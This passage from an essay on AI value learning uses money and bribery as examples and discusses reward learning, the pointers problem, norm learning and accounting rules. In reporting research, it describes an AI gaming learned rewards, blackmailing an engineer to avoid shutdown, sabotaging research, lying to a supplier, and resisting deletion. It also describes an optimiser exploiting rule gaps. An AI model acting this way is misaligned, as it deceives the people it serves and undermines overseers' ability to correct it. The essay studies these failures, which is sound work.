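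Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that a model can completely confuse means with ends. If every comparison is between single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons connect all the situations, the model learns each situation's total expected value and treats it as immediate reward. The coin's reward then equals the value of everything the person expects to buy with it, plus a constant.

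Rewarding an agent for useful steps can do harm, even though the agent should take those steps. Marklund and colleagues show this with an example that has three situations, retold here with money. Ordinary life is worth 0 a day, and on average 100 days pass before the next chance to work an overtime shift. The shift is a day of misery, worth −1, and pays for a one-day holiday worth 20. A full cycle takes about 102 days and yields 19, or roughly 0.19 a day.

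Suppose the learned reward for a day of overtime is +1, a twentieth of the reward for the holiday. The full cycle then scores 21, or about 0.21 a day, while working overtime every day scores 1 a day. An assistant that maximises the learned reward will therefore arrange endless overtime, and its owner will get −1 a day, the worst average possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this example, mixing even a small fixed share of expected value into the reward leads to the same result if the wait is long enough and the holiday good enough.

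The theorem covers only their example, and they doubt that real learned rewards will fit their definition of the mixture exactly. They identify two features that make the mistake dangerous. The end must be hard to reach often, and an agent must be able to repeat some means easily at well below average reward. Earning money can fit the second description well, because a bank balance can always go up by another dollar.

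Marklund and colleagues recount a similar case from an earlier study, in which agents learned to play Atari games from rewards that a model had learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward for being close to success.

Marklund and Van Roy's remedy is to score a clip by its rewards plus the value the person expects after it ends. The learner estimates the two separately, so a coin can have a high expected value and no reward. Two clips show how choices could reveal this. In the first, a stranger hands someone a coin, which then falls down a drain. In the second, nothing happens. Both end with the person empty-handed, so the expected future is the same and cancels out. At *β* = 1, a coin-lover chooses the first clip with probability 0.73, for the pleasure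 of having briefly had the coin, while a meal-lover is indifferent. This is a much cheaper test than closing the shops. (It may not be a good one with real people, who hate losing money even when they end up no poorer.)

Marklund and Van Roy's method also allows for false beliefs. Another method, which scores each action by how much worse it is than the best available, assumes that the person understands the environment. If someone hoards withdrawn banknotes because they haven't heard about the withdrawal, that method would infer that they like the notes themselves. Marklund and Van Roy's method can attribute the hoarding to what the person expects the notes to buy. They prove that it recovers the right rewards under two assumptions, one of which is that people's choices between clips are consistent with how they imagine the future unfolding.

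None of this helps if the clips leave out what people care about. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives an example in *The Pointers Problem*. An AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks it as high as a peaceful world. If a few pictures do show mass graves on the news, the AI may learn only that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

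Payments have the same problem on a smaller scale. A rater who compares two account statements will pick the one with 12,000 dollars over the one with 10,000, and can't see that the extra 2,000 was a bribe. If raters mark a plan down whenever a newspaper reports bribery, a model may learn to hide bribery. A preference model trained on bank records would give the same score to Maria paying a painter and Maria bribing an inspector.

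*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a component of a model may predict people's comparisons well without corresponding to any stable value they hold. It recommends checking whether the component still appears when developers resample the data and whether it generalises to new questions, and asking people whether the label fits. A component labelled "likes money" might really mean "expects prices to stay the same", and asking people about a case where the shops are shut would be a good way to find out.

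### Wanting things to be so

Wentworth's essay is about a difficulty that would remain even if the AI could watch everything and the person never made a mistake in reasoning. It treats the person as an ideal decision-maker with a causal model of the world. The variables in the model are *X*, the person's utility function is *u*, and the person chooses actions *A* to maximise

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A*)].

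E is the average over what the person thinks might happen, and "do" means that the person takes the action rather than just learning of it. Most of the variables in *X* are latent, meaning the person never observes them directly and has to infer them. Trees and other people's feelings are both latent, because only light reaches our eyes.

Suppose a woman gives 50 dollars to a charity that digs wells. She wants people she will never meet to have clean water, and doesn't just want to believe that they have it. But she acts on her estimate of whether they have it, so if the charity sends her convincing photographs of wells that don't exist, she will keep giving as she would to an honest charity. An AI that maximises her estimate therefore has an incentive to produce more convincing photographs, even if no wells are dug.

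The alternative is for the AI to make the thing itself true, which requires working out what her variable refers to in the world. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Sometimes the variable refers to nothing. For example, somebody may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, and it isn't obvious what an AI should do for them if there are no ghosts. The AI could use the person's model of the world and inherit its errors, or use its own, better model, which may not contain the variable the person cares about.

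Institutions make the second possibility quite realistic. Hindriks and Guala argued that "owns" only abbreviates a set of rules about who uses what. A machine that predicted everyone's behaviour from those rules might have no variable for ownership, even if the people it served cared a great deal about who owned a house. Demski gives a similar example about depression. People treat it as one hidden condition, but many psychologists regard it as a cluster of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI that tracked the symptoms separately would still have to help people who wanted to be rid of depression, and convincing them that it had gone would not count as helping.

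Demski disagrees with Wentworth about the solution. Demski thinks it is a mistake to find the best translation between the two models and impose it from outside, because people have preferences about how to handle a mismatch. Even an AI with a perfect copy of someone's utility function could alarm them. If it became convinced that the dollar would collapse on Tuesday and spent their savings on tinned fish, they would object unless they trusted the prediction. So Demski wants the AI to learn both what people want and the standards for belief they would endorse on reflection, since the standards they actually use are often poor.

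Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, later studied when translation is possible at all. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. They prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's if it meets two conditions, and that no weaker conditions guarantee this. The observations must be independent of each other once the variable is known, and each observation must reveal the variable by itself. The result holds approximately when the conditions do. Temperature roughly meets them in a gas at equilibrium, because every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature and the chunks have nothing else in common.

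Whether a currency works comes close to qualifying. Suppose each shop takes the notes 99 per cent of the time if the currency is sound and 1 per cent of the time if it has collapsed, independently of the other shops. Someone who starts with even odds has one bit of uncertainty, and a visit to any single shop reduces it to about 0.08 bits. Whether Maria's 100 dollars were a present or a bribe doesn't qualify, because the bank record leaves the whole bit of uncertainty and the evidence that would settle it is in a few particular places. An AI may well learn the distinction anyway, but this theorem doesn't guarantee that its version would match Maria's or Daniel's. The theorem offers some support for thinking that machines and people will share a concept of working money, but hardly any for thinking they will share a concept of a payment's social meaning.

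### Diamonds and dollars

The related problem of ontology identification starts with the machine's model of the world. An ontology is the set of basic things such a model is made of. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online alignment reference work Arbital, introduces the problem with an imaginary machine that has unlimited computing power and the single goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a deliberately easy choice because its amount is the number of carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, which can be counted without settling any question about human values.

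The goal is still hard to write down. A very general learner might consider every program that could predict its camera's input. The best of those programs may contain a detailed model of the world, but nobody knows how to find the number of diamonds in an arbitrary program's model. Rewarding the machine for *pictures* of diamonds would only lead it to put pictures in front of its camera.

The designers could instead restrict the machine to models built out of atoms, and have it count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. This works until the machine discovers nuclear physics. Its models can't contain protons, so the simplest model that fits the experiments describes a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the machine's camera. The machine then tries to make diamonds in that imaginary outer universe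 and ignores the real one. A person who learned about protons would decide that carbon atoms are the ones with six. Arbital calls this step rebinding the utility function, and reports that nobody has a formula for it.

A dollar has no physical definition, since even an atom-for-atom copy of a banknote is a forgery. A designer with a complete theory of physics could write a test for diamond but not for a dollar. A test for dollars would have to identify the parts of the machine's model that represent the issuer, the records and the people who accept dollars.

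Dollars are an easier case than diamonds in one respect. The discovery of quarks changed the scientific account of what diamonds are made of but didn't change anyone's bank balance, so a machine that already represented banks and customers could revise its physics without losing track of the money. It would need to keep up with changes to institutions, which people make more often than physicists revise the theory of matter. Arbital notes that even the diamond machine would have to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier than ordinary carbon but bonds in the same way, counts as carbon. The dollar machine would similarly have to decide whether a 50-dollar gift card counts as 50 dollars, and what to do when the shop that issued it closes.

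Such decisions depend on what the category is for. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses title to land as an example. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, to an indefinite height. Once aeroplanes were invented, this rule would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946. The new rule did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. A learner that recorded only the preference "ownership extends upwards without limit" could not have worked this out, because it would not know why people wanted the old rule.

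### Learning the reasons

An assistant may not need to know whether people want money or what it buys. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a distinction made by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An ambitious learner tries to find out what people want in the very long run, well enough that if they all disappeared tomorrow, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation they would want. A narrow learner learns the smaller goals they are pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment.

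A narrow learner can learn that its owner likes to keep 2,000 dollars in the current account, and move money accordingly, without representing whether the owner values dollars as a means or an end. As long as dollars still buy things, that is probably all anyone wants from it. But people drop an instrumental goal when it stops serving its purpose, and a learner that never represented the purpose won't detect this. It may keep topping up the account while the currency collapses. An ambitious learner, which represents the owner's real wishes, would avoid this mistake if it could be built. However, it might also pursue goals quite different from its owner's for months or years because it had inferred that they served those wishes.

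De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes something in between, which is to represent why people value things and use the reasons to predict the rest. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion would threaten other things that nearly everyone values. In his formula, the value of an outcome *o* is

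*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over other outcomes *x*,

where *r*(*o*) is what *o* is worth for its own sake, and the impact is the difference *o* makes to the expected value of *x*.

Suppose having a coin raises the meal-lover's chance of a meal from 5 to 95 per cent, and the meal is worth 1. The coin has no value for its own sake, but its impact is 0.95 − 0.05, so it is worth 0.9. When the shops shut, the chance is 5 per cent with or without the coin, and the coin's value drops to zero. A coin-lover might also value the coin at 0.9, but all of that would be in *r*, the value for its own sake, so shutting the shops would change nothing. An ordinary utility function would store 0.9 for both people and could not distinguish them. The formula also covers tokens that nobody has seen the person use. If people can start buying meals with blue glass beads, the learner can predict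 that the meal-lover will want beads.

The formula works less well for presents. De Font-Reaulx counts only what an outcome would cause, and deliberately leaves out what it reveals about its causes. That is right for vaccinations, but Daniel may value Maria's wedding present of money mainly because it shows that she is fond of him, and her fondness is the cause of the present. The formula would count what he could buy with the money and perhaps some effect on the friendship. It could include the value he places on this sign of her fondness only as part of *r*, as though he liked the banknotes for their own sake.

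*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that learned rewards generally have no explicit link to particular human values. A system can learn to behave acceptably in a cooperative game without representing what any value means. The paper proposes learning explicit specifications of values, starting with which values are relevant to a decision. For a purchase, these might be thrift and generosity, and a system that represented them separately could at least express the difference between a present and a bargain. Some critics doubt that systems should learn preferences at all and would have them learn norms instead.

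De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do about wants that rest on false beliefs, such as a smoker's belief that smoking is nearly harmless. The person hoarding withdrawn banknotes has a want of this kind. The assistant could mention the deadline for taking the notes to the bank, an option that most of the methods above leave out. An owner who then takes them in promptly wanted what they could buy, while one who still keeps them may be a collector.

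## Teaching AI systems norms and purposes as well as preferences

Suppose Maria would rather pay Daniel, the inspector, 100 dollars than repair her café's kitchen, and Daniel would rather have the money than fail the café. An assistant that had learned both preferences perfectly could satisfy them by arranging the bribe. The payment is wrong because Daniel holds an office that exists to protect the people who eat at the café, and neither of their preferences has to reflect that.

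Some researchers therefore want AI systems to learn norms, the shared rules and expectations that guide behaviour, along with the purposes those norms serve. They mostly accept that preferences are useful evidence, but argue that preferences leave out much of what makes something a payment, a vote or a bribe.

### What a ranking leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) calls the usual approach "preferentist". This approach treats people's preferences as an adequate representation of their values, and has AI systems satisfy those preferences as far as possible. But a preference records only that somebody ranks one option above another, not why, and the reason often determines how they would rank an option they haven't seen before.

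Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates something, as "healthy" does, and thin if it mainly evaluates, as "better" does. "Bribe" seems clearly thick, because it describes who paid whom for what and also condemns the payment. A utility function can assign low numbers to both a bribe and cold soup, but nothing in those numbers shows that the bribe is wrong while the soup is only disappointing.

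Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about social practices in *Full-Stack Alignment*. Clapping is how an audience expresses appreciation, but a model that contains only individual preferences has to suppose that people enjoy clapping or that it brings them some later benefit. A model of Maria's choices could likewise record that she prefers a banknote to blank paper but leave out the rule that makes the note money.

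Voting is hard to explain by individual preferences alone. Suppose a vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election, and the right result is worth 5,000 dollars to the voter. Her expected gain is half a cent, so she should stay at home if the trip takes 10 dollars' worth of her time. If all her party's supporters reason like this, the party gets no votes. Edelman and colleagues point out that many people instead ask what would happen if everyone in their position did the same.

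A preference theorist can answer that the voter has a further preference for doing her share, worth more to her than 10 dollars, and that people's preferences about payments depend on who holds which office. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a utility function can cover whole histories rather than single outcomes, and that rewards which change with the context may be good enough for a system with a limited job, such as buying groceries. But they worry that such a flexible function can fit any behaviour. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, but a function that gives a value of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases fits just as well.

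The number of possible contexts also grows quickly. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts can affect what a payment means, including whether the recipient is an official and whether he is about to decide the payer's case. That makes 2^10, or 1,024, situations, and a system that learned preferences separately for each would need data on all of them. The norm that officials take no money from people whose cases they are deciding covers 256 of these situations. A preference theorist could have the system search people's choices for such patterns, and it might well find this one, but it would then have learned a norm, even if its designers called it something else.

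Other theorists would correct preferences for ignorance and bias before using them. Edelman and colleagues reply that choosing which corrections to make depends on values from outside the preferences. Such corrections also wouldn't help with the bribe, since Maria and Daniel could both be calm and fully informed and still want it.

### Implied terms

Someone who asks an employee to get a café through its inspection doesn't add "without bribing anyone". *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such unstated conditions to the gaps in contracts. Even a promise that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars, leaves terms out. The parties probably didn't intend the seller to have to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to have to pay for rotten peas. Law and custom supply the missing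 terms.

People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything, and because some conditions would be too costly to write down or impossible for a court to check. They may also leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge decide later with better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that designers write incomplete reward functions for much the same reasons, so errors in them are routine and largely unavoidable. For example, an AI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game circled to hit targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on systems that can fill the gaps as people do, by drawing on institutions such as law and culture.

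For a goal measured in dollars, this would improve on a list of prohibitions. An employee told to increase a company's wealth knows, without being told, not to issue vouchers for oil the company doesn't have. But employees also want to protect their reputations and stay out of prison. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that once an AI's reward differs from what its designer wants, the AI and the designer are in effect playing a game against each other. The AI might understand an implied term and still treat it as an obstacle.

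In *Learning Normativity*, Demski argues that norms come from complicated negotiation between people, so designers needn't treat them as the result of maximising anything. His main example is language. Children hear many mistakes but still learn to tell correct usage from what people happen to say, even though nobody can state all the rules. Demski wants AI systems to learn norms this way and to accept correction at every level, including how they interpret corrections. In a town where nine in ten inspectors take bribes, a system that imitated inspectors would take bribes too. The kind of system Demski wants might notice that inspectors hide the bribes and that people complain about them, and conclude that the practice is a mistake even though it is common.

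What people accept can also change after training. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers collect people's judgements at one moment, so the finished system optimises for a snapshot of their preferences. A snapshot from October 2016 of how Indians valued 500-rupee notes would have been badly wrong a few weeks later, when the government withdrew the notes. A list of norms would have gone out of date just as fast, unless it included the government's power to withdraw notes.

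Norms conflict, too. Daniel ought to judge impartially as an inspector and accept presents graciously as a groom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have each AI system follow the standards appropriate to its social role, which everyone with a stake in them should negotiate and agree on. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes a similar view, and adds that such standards may sometimes override preferences. This approach settles Daniel's case fairly easily, because most people would agree that his duty as an inspector comes first. It is less helpful when people do not agree on the roles themselves, as with the rival claimants to houses after German reunification.

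### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want to align AI systems and institutions together, because an AI that perfectly serves a company with the wrong goals will still do harm. They describe how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" in a recommender system, then daily active users for the company, and finally quarterly revenue in the market, which doesn't measure whether anyone felt connected.

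They propose replacing such measures with thick models of value. A thick model represents values and norms in a structured way that limits what can count as a value or a norm. They compare it to a grammar, which constrains how people combine words without deciding what anyone should say. Under such a model, a value might have to be part of living well, not merely a means to something else. A rule might count as a norm only if a community accepts it or it helps people cooperate. The model might also include tests of whether a consideration remains useful from many points of view, or whether a change of values corrects a mistake in the old ones.

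The requirement that values be more than means rules out acquiring wealth, which Edelman and colleagues give as an example of something a system should leave out when it collects people's values. Tyler's goal would therefore not qualify as a value, and the system would have to ask what the owner wanted the wealth for.

Their main example of separating values from passing preferences is a method developed by Oliver Klingefjord and others, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult choice and asks what they would pay attention to when making it. One question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first wanted it to tell her not to, because of the Bible. On reflection, they cared whether she could consult mentors with more life experience and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. The method keeps criteria like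 these and discards slogans. Participants then judge whether moving from one value to another would make someone wiser in a particular situation, and the researchers combine these judgements into a graph to find the values that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win.

An interview about Maria's wedding present might start with "I want to give him 100 dollars" and end with "I want him to know I'm happy for him, without feeling that he owes me anything". An assistant could work out from the second answer that a warm letter might do as well as the 100 dollars, and that 1,000 dollars would probably do worse.

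A thick model may be no easier to specify than a utility function. Somebody has to decide when a thing is merely a means, and if a person sincerely loves coins for their own sake, the interviewer could discard what they care about most. Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The 89 per cent figure measures whether people found the procedure fair, not whether an AI would act well on the results.

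For markets, they propose AI-assisted intermediaries that negotiate for large groups of customers and pay suppliers according to how much customers' lives improve by the customers' own standards. Suppose a gym has 1,000 members who each pay 40 dollars a month. It receives 40,000 dollars a month whether or not anyone gets fitter. An intermediary might instead pay 100 dollars a month for each member who has gained the energy they joined for, which comes to the same total if 400 have. A coaching programme that costs 6,000 dollars and helps another 100 members would then earn the gym an extra 4,000 dollars after costs, whereas under subscriptions it would only be an expense.

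This is supposed to preserve meaning by tying the payment to what people wanted the service for. But if the gym could get the same 100 members to *report* more energy by spending 1,000 dollars on free smoothies before the survey, it would gain 9,000 dollars instead of 4,000. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among their open questions, and Goodhart's law suggests it will be a hard one. The payments might also damage some of what they reward. If the gym paid regulars to befriend lonely newcomers, the newcomers would probably value the friendship less once they found out. Edelman and colleagues also suggest a higher tax on activity with little connection to human well-being, such as zero-sum financial speculation, though the tax office would need to measure well-being too.

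### A payment with its purpose attached

The software design by Cunha and colleagues, which attaches a purpose to each status, is much less ambitious, but it is explicit enough that we can trace a single payment through it. In their example, an agent called Bob wants a book and an agent called Tom wants to sell one.

| Stage | What happens in the bookshop |
|---|---|
| Goal | Bob's program contains the goal of having a book |
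| Purpose | Bob searches the shop's list of purposes and finds "having a book" under the status "pay" |
| Rule | Bob looks up what counts as paying in this shop and finds that a transfer does |
| Action | Bob makes the transfer |
| Status | The shop's system treats the transfer as a payment |
| Result | Tom recognises the payment and hands over the book, and Bob can tell that he has achieved his goal |

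The purposes are in a separate document from the shop's rules, which helps when agents come from different programmers. Alice's goal is to "get a book" and François's is to "obtenir a book", and their plans may use other words for paying, such as "remit". With the document, the shop's programmers only have to link each agent's goal to the status "pay". Otherwise, somebody would have to rewrite the agents or add a rule to the shop for every new word.

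Cunha and colleagues did not implement the design in working software. They also acknowledge that developers write the list of purposes, rather than the agents agreeing on it among themselves. If Tom stopped recognising transfers, the list would still include having a book as a purpose of paying, and Bob would lose his money.

### A bribe that breaks no rule of payment

Suppose Maria and Daniel each have an agent of this kind. Maria's agent aims to have a safety certificate, and Daniel's aims to have 100 dollars. Under the town's rules, a transfer counts as a payment, and an inspector's signature on the right form counts as a certificate. Maria owns the money, the transfer reaches the right account, Daniel declares it for tax, and he signs the form himself. Each agent finds a status whose purpose matches its goal, and both succeed.

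The design misses the bribe because it lists purposes only for the agents that use a status. A certificate also has a purpose for people who take no part in the exchange, which is to let diners know that the kitchen is safe. Suppose 80 per cent of kitchens are safe, and that honest inspectors pass all of these and mistakenly pass a tenth of the rest. A certified kitchen is then safe with probability

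0.8 / (0.8 + 0.02) = 0.98.

If the owner of every unsafe kitchen buys a signature, all kitchens have certificates, and the probability that a certified kitchen is safe falls to 0.8, the same as for a kitchen chosen at random. Each certificate is formally valid, but diners learn nothing from it.

A developer could add to the document the diners' purpose and a rule that a signature counts only if the inspector judged the kitchen on its condition. An agent that worked out what certificates would be worth if every owner bought one could then reject the plan. A preference theorist who included the diners' preferences would reject the bribe only if the diners' losses exceeded its benefits. If passing is worth 900 dollars to Maria and 200 diners each suffer a loss worth 2 dollars, the bribe produces a net gain of 500 dollars, since the 100 dollars Maria pays Daniel cancels out. The theorist could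 also count the damage to public trust in certificates, but a single bribe reduces that trust very little.

The money in the wedding card is a harder case, because none of these rules can show whether it would sway Daniel. Under professional norms, he can declare the present and ask a colleague to inspect the kitchen, so nobody has to work out whether it would sway him or what Maria meant by it. An assistant that knew these norms could give good advice without answering either question, which seems to me a more realistic aim than inferring motives from payments.

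The approach is harder to defend when the institution itself is unjust. Suppose the town's inspectors fail every café owned by an immigrant until the owner pays a bribe. A system that had learned to respect the inspector's office would refuse to pay, and an honest owner's café would stay closed. If it had instead learned that the office in that town served to keep immigrants out, it might help to do so. Edelman and colleagues hope that a model containing the reasons behind norms could tell moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from arbitrary change. But the model would need some standard for judging those reasons, and people who disagree about an institution will often disagree about the standard too.

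### Teaching the reasons

A system could represent all these purposes without acting on them. The best evidence on whether teaching reasons changes behaviour comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it acted unethically to reach its goal in fictional scenarios designed to tempt it. In one scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

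| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resists | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it resists and discusses its values and ethics | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, about 85 million text tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising people on ethical dilemmas, 3 million text tokens | About 1% |

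So showing the model good behaviour in nearly identical situations helped surprisingly little, while adding the reasons helped a lot. The advice conversations are the most interesting result, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on them worked as well as training on a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why), the rate rose to 19 per cent.

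In a separate experiment, a model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent after training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, though the stories were not about blackmail.

These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of reasons, since the better answers may also have been more careful in other ways. The "reasons" were also explanations written for the user, not the model's private reasoning. An experiment described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* isolates the effect of reasons better. Chloe Li and colleagues had two copies of a model read different documents, then trained both on identical preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese and not Brie de Meaux. One copy's documents explained these preferences by pro-American values, and the other's explained them by affordability. The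 first copy went on to favour pro-American policies, and the second came to prefer accessible products in art and fashion.

This supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' claim that the same preferences can extend to new cases in different ways, depending on the reasons behind them. It also means that a developer who gives a model bad reasons can expect it to generalise from them. Li's team found that models given only rules tended to reinterpret them to excuse harmful acts, for instance by treating their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. Explaining the values behind the rules worked better, as did giving concrete guidance rather than general principles, so models still need detail even when they are given reasons.

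Edelman and colleagues had argued that values written as ordinary text have too little structure for reliable reasoning. The experiments are some evidence against this claim, because all the training material was ordinary text. But the text that worked best contained the justifications that Edelman and colleagues want models to represent.

In their most effective instructions for generating training examples, Kutasov and colleagues told the model to argue loudly for changing a rule it finds unjust, but to leave the final decision to humans. An assistant trained this way would presumably help the immigrant café owner to appeal or to contact a newspaper, but would not pay the inspector. That is a defensible policy for a machine that may be wrong about which rules are unjust, although the owner bears the consequences.

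None of these experiments tested bribery, and success in one setting may not carry over to another. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Kutasov and colleagues had already found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained directly on scenarios like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to check whether the reasons a model gives are the ones it acts on.

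Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Training an AI to run a business by trial and error, with profit as its reward, could easily reward cheating. By May 2026 Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, and Claude Opus 5.5 still lied to its soda supplier that September.

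## Is money as hard to specify as human welfare?

The reader who answered Tyler in 2008 thought that teaching an AI what dollars are would be about as hard as teaching it to judge human happiness. The comment is only a few sentences long, but a fuller argument along the same lines would go like this:

1. What counts as money depends on human attitudes and purposes.
2. The wealth that people want an AI to produce is wealth worth having.
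3. So a designer who wants to specify that wealth has to specify what people value.
4. Specifying what people value is as hard as specifying welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person.
5. So money is as hard to specify as welfare.

The argument starts with money but then shifts to wealth worth having. A person could know exactly what a dollar is without knowing whether more dollars would do anyone good.

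### The attitudes that money depends on

Money depends on how people treat it, but only on some of their attitudes. If everyone in Britain lost interest in friendship, music and football overnight, they would buy different things, but shops would still take their ten-pound notes. If they kept these interests but stopped expecting anyone else to accept the notes, the notes would quickly become worthless.

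A designer can describe what people expect of each other, and which rules they accept about banknotes, without describing everything else they care about. The rule about which side of the road to drive on also depends on human attitudes, but it takes only one sentence to state. Welfare is different because it probably depends on more of what a person cares about. For example, someone who has lost all interest in friendship probably gains much less from having friends.

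A defender of the 2008 claim could reply that these attitudes settle only familiar cases and that, as Yudkowsky argued, new technology creates cases that old examples don't settle. New kinds of money are a good test of whether it creates such cases for money too.

### How lawyers and accountants handle new cases

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states adopt, defines money as a medium of exchange that a government has authorised or adopted. In 2021 El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender, which on a literal reading of the definition made it money under the Code. The drafters responded in 2022 by excluding electronic currencies that were already in use before a government adopted them. To do this, they had to know why commercial law treats money differently from other property, but they didn't need a view about what makes a person's life go well.

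Accountants meet such cases more often, because companies have to report how much cash they have. American companies can include "cash equivalents" in the total. Deloitte's *FASB Proposes Enhancements to Disclosures About Cash Equivalents* (2026) quotes the official definition, which covers short-term investments that convert readily into a known amount of cash and are so near maturity that changes in interest rates hardly affect their value. Generally, the investment must have had no more than three months left to run when the company acquired it. A three-year Treasury note counts if the company bought it three months before maturity, but not if the company bought it when it was issued, even once it has only three months left. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, but a computer could apply it using only the dates.

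Stablecoins are harder to classify. Their issuers design them to keep the same value as something else, usually the dollar. A June presentation from the Financial Accounting Foundation (2026) notes that the term has no agreed definition, and separates coins backed by reserves from algorithmic ones, which typically try to hold their price by adjusting the supply of coins. In August the Foundation's standards board, FASB, proposed some worked examples. The Journal of Accountancy's *FASB proposal addresses whether certain digital assets are cash equivalents* describes the proposal as a response to uncertainty among people who use the standards. In each example, a company holds 100 coins meant to be worth a dollar each.

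| The company's position | Are the coins cash equivalents? |
|---|---|
| It can redeem them from the issuer on demand, and the issuer keeps enough cash and short-term Treasury bills in a separate account to cover every coin | Yes |
| The reserves are the same, but the company can't redeem the coins from the issuer and would have to sell them on an exchange for about a dollar each | No |
| It can redeem them on demand, but the issuer's reserves are gold and other crypto assets | No |

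Two companies can therefore hold the same coin and classify it differently. The proposal also requires that redemption involve no "significant" fees and no "undue delay", and that the reserves be "segregated", but FASB doesn't define any of these terms, so applying them takes a lot of judgement. Once the GENIUS Act, a new American law, takes effect, companies generally won't be allowed to treat a stablecoin as cash if its issuer lacks official permission. FASB considered rewriting the definition of cash equivalents but chose to add examples, which it thought would be quicker and less likely to have unintended consequences.

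So new cases call for judgement, as the 2008 claim would lead us to expect. But the judgement serves the narrow purpose of showing investors how easily a company could pay its bills. Anyone who understands that purpose can see why gold is a riskier reserve than Treasury bills, whatever they think about friendship or happiness. The boundary of a category can depend on people's purposes and still be fairly easy to specify if those purposes are simple.

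El Salvador exposed a gap in American law without trying to, and the rules are less reliable when somebody is looking for gaps. Suppose a company has 10 million dollars of Treasury notes that it bought three years ago and that mature in three months. An AI with the goal of increasing cash equivalents could sell them and buy identical notes from another seller. The company would then report nearly 10 million dollars more in cash equivalents but be no better able to pay its bills. An auditor might object, and FASB could change the rule. But FASB allowed three months just for comments on its stablecoin proposal, and a strong optimiser could find the next gap much faster than that.

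### Wealth worth having

Whether a designer has to specify what people value depends on what "worth having" means. It could mean only that the owner can spend the money on whatever they want. People who hire an investment manager usually want this, and the manager doesn't need to know how the client will spend the profits. Money is useful in large part because it lets people work for each other without agreeing on what is worth buying.

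"Worth having" could also mean that the owner would be glad, all things considered, that the AI had produced the wealth. An owner might regret a fortune if the AI had bankrupted a friend or poisoned a river to make it. The argument needs this stronger meaning, because the weaker one doesn't require the designer to specify what the owner values apart from money.

For an investment manager, the difference between the two meanings is small, because the law and the manager's limited powers protect most of what the client cares about. The difference grows as the system becomes more powerful. Suppose an owner cares about 100 things besides money, and a trading program could damage 2 of them while a far more capable system could damage 90. If each pair of things at risk needs its own judgement about trade-offs, the trading program's designer has one to make and the more capable system's designer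 has 4,005 (90 × 89 / 2). A few prohibitions might be enough for the trading program, but the more capable system would need something close to a full account of what its owner values.

### Rival theories of welfare

Philosophers commonly sort theories of welfare into three groups, as Derek Parfit did in 1984. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. Objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them.

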